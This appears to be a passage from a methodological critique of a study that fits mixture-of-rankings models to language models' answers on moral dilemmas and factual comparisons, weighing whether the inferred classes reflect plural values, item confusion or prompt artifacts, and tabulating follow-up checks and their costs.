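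Chawla and colleagues attribute these classes to "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its classes and 41st in the largest class, although Denver is the 19th largest American city. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% on average. Qwen 2.5 14B showed a similar pattern with Louisville.

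This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the reading of the moral classes as plural values. The same model and the same kind of data give several classes in both tasks, and Chawla and colleagues interpret them as confusion when the question is factual and as plural values when it is moral. The statistical results can't distinguish between these interpretations. A language model could be as unsure how to treat an executive as it is about the size of Denver, without holding two moral views.

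The paper's description of Gemma 3 12B fits this possibility. In one of its moral classes, the model saves pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers, and its classes match neither of the two main human views. The classes could still reflect a coherent outlook that people find strange, but there is no obvious principle behind them.

The evidence that moral classes are not just a product of the questionnaire's format is strongest for Gemma 3 12B. It had several classes on moral dilemmas but only one on populations and one on half-lives, where the options were ordered and lettered by the same procedure. Gemma 4 31B had one class on each factual task and only one on the moral dilemmas. Each of the other five models had several classes on at least one factual task. Even for Gemma 3 12B, the factual tasks are an incomplete control, because position and letters have the most influence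 when nothing else strongly favors either option, and that may happen more often with moral dilemmas.

The populations task also shows that a large number of classes need not improve prediction. On this task, the mixture predicted little or no better than a single ordering. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the fits being nearly single-class, but four of the seven models had an effective number of classes above 2.

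Another check would be to refit the model without the most troublesome items. If removing Denver and Louisville reduces the number of classes to one, the classes were mostly about those cities. The researcher could then remove the same number of the most inconsistent pedestrians from the moral task. Classes that represent broad moral views should remain after this.

### How many classes win counts can determine

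Win counts cannot show that a class lasts from one answer to the next, and they may not determine as many as five classes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that exact win rates among five or more items determine two Bradley–Terry classes, except for rare combinations of utilities. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), many other cases remain open. The proof does not cover the model that Chawla and colleagues fit, which has up to five classes and gives each a guessing rate.

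Guessing makes one of the exceptions important. In the human data, the class with a 26% share roughly reverses the preferences of the class with a 59% share. If the reversal were exact and both classes had equally strong preferences, together they would produce the same win rates as one class that guesses in 61% of its answers. The real reversal is not exact, but distinguishing the two classes from a single guessing class depends on those smaller differences. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods for other mixtures often rely on several comparisons known to come from the same class, which single answers don't provide.

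Effective numbers near 5 need particular caution because the model allowed at most five classes. A value of 4.9 means five classes of nearly equal size, with shares of, say, 25%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 15%. This might happen because the data contain more than five classes, or because of *label switching*, in which the fitting procedure exchanges the numbers of two classes partway through. Chawla and colleagues report strong switching and realign the classes afterwards. Any errors in the realignment would make the average shares look more equal than they are.

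Their simulations generated answers from the mixture model itself, so they test the method only when its assumptions are true. With five real classes, the estimated utilities correlated at 0.95 with the true ones, but the smaller classes were less accurate and the method underestimated guessing. The method failed to recover the classes when there were many with similar rankings, or when guessing dominated. The simulations do not show what happens when the data contain letter effects, uneven noise or different wordings.

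Chawla and colleagues list the lack of independent validation among their study's limitations. They suggest looking for the classes in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. Either would bear more directly on the idea of a parliament than another fit to the same win counts.

### A verdict for each check

The verdicts below apply to the published analyses. "Not run" means that the classes might still pass.

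| Check | Verdict | Cheapest way to settle or improve it |
|---|---|---|
| More intransitivity than one ordering with equal noise allows | Passed | Check the test's false alarms on simulated Bradley–Terry data |
| Comparison with uneven noise, attribute rules and a flexible curve | Not run | Fit them to the same training pairs and predict the same held-out pairs |
| Both orders shown equally often | Passed | None needed |
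| Position effect in the class model | Not run | Keep the two orders separate and add a position term |
| Letters balanced within each pair | Failed, if the code follows the printed algorithm | Inspect the letters in the saved prompts and add a term for each letter |
| Intransitivity within each wording | Passed for wording, but position could explain it | Average the two orders within each wording |
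| Same classes in each wording, with and without a role | Not run | Refit the mixture within each wording |
| Prediction of new pairs | Passed on moral dilemmas and half-lives in most models | Add the flexible single-ordering curve to the comparison |
| Prediction under a new wording | Not run | Hold out one wording at a time |
| Reversed questions | Not run | Ask which pedestrian to save as well as which to sacrifice |
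| One class on city populations | Passed in three models, failed in four | Refit without the most inconsistent cities |
| Number of classes below the limit | Failed for values close to 5 | Raise the limit and compare several fits |
| Classes that last beyond one answer | Not run | Ask several questions in separate calls after the same opening |
| Evidence from reasoning, activations or other behavior | Not run | Compare saved reasoning on pairs where the classes disagree |

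Most of these steps can use the answers already collected. The best place to start is the moral dilemmas, with a separate fit for each wording. Seven models and four wordings make 28 fits, which would take roughly 900 to 2,700 processor-core hours at the rate Chawla and colleagues budgeted for their main fits. They budgeted at least 17,000 core hours for their simulations. If the same classes appear with and without the role, the role doesn't produce them, which rules out the most obvious artifact. If each wording has one class of its own, the classes reflect differences between prompts rather than subagents.

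The checks on letters and reversed questions may require new data, but not much. Four of the seven models answered all four tasks in a total of seven GPU-hours. One of them is Gemma 3 12B, which has several moral classes but a single class on both factual tasks. To test whether its classes last, a researcher could write 200 openings and ask 12 moral questions after each, in separate calls. This would take 2,400 calls, about a quarter of the 9,800 needed to ask every moral pair once in each wording and order.
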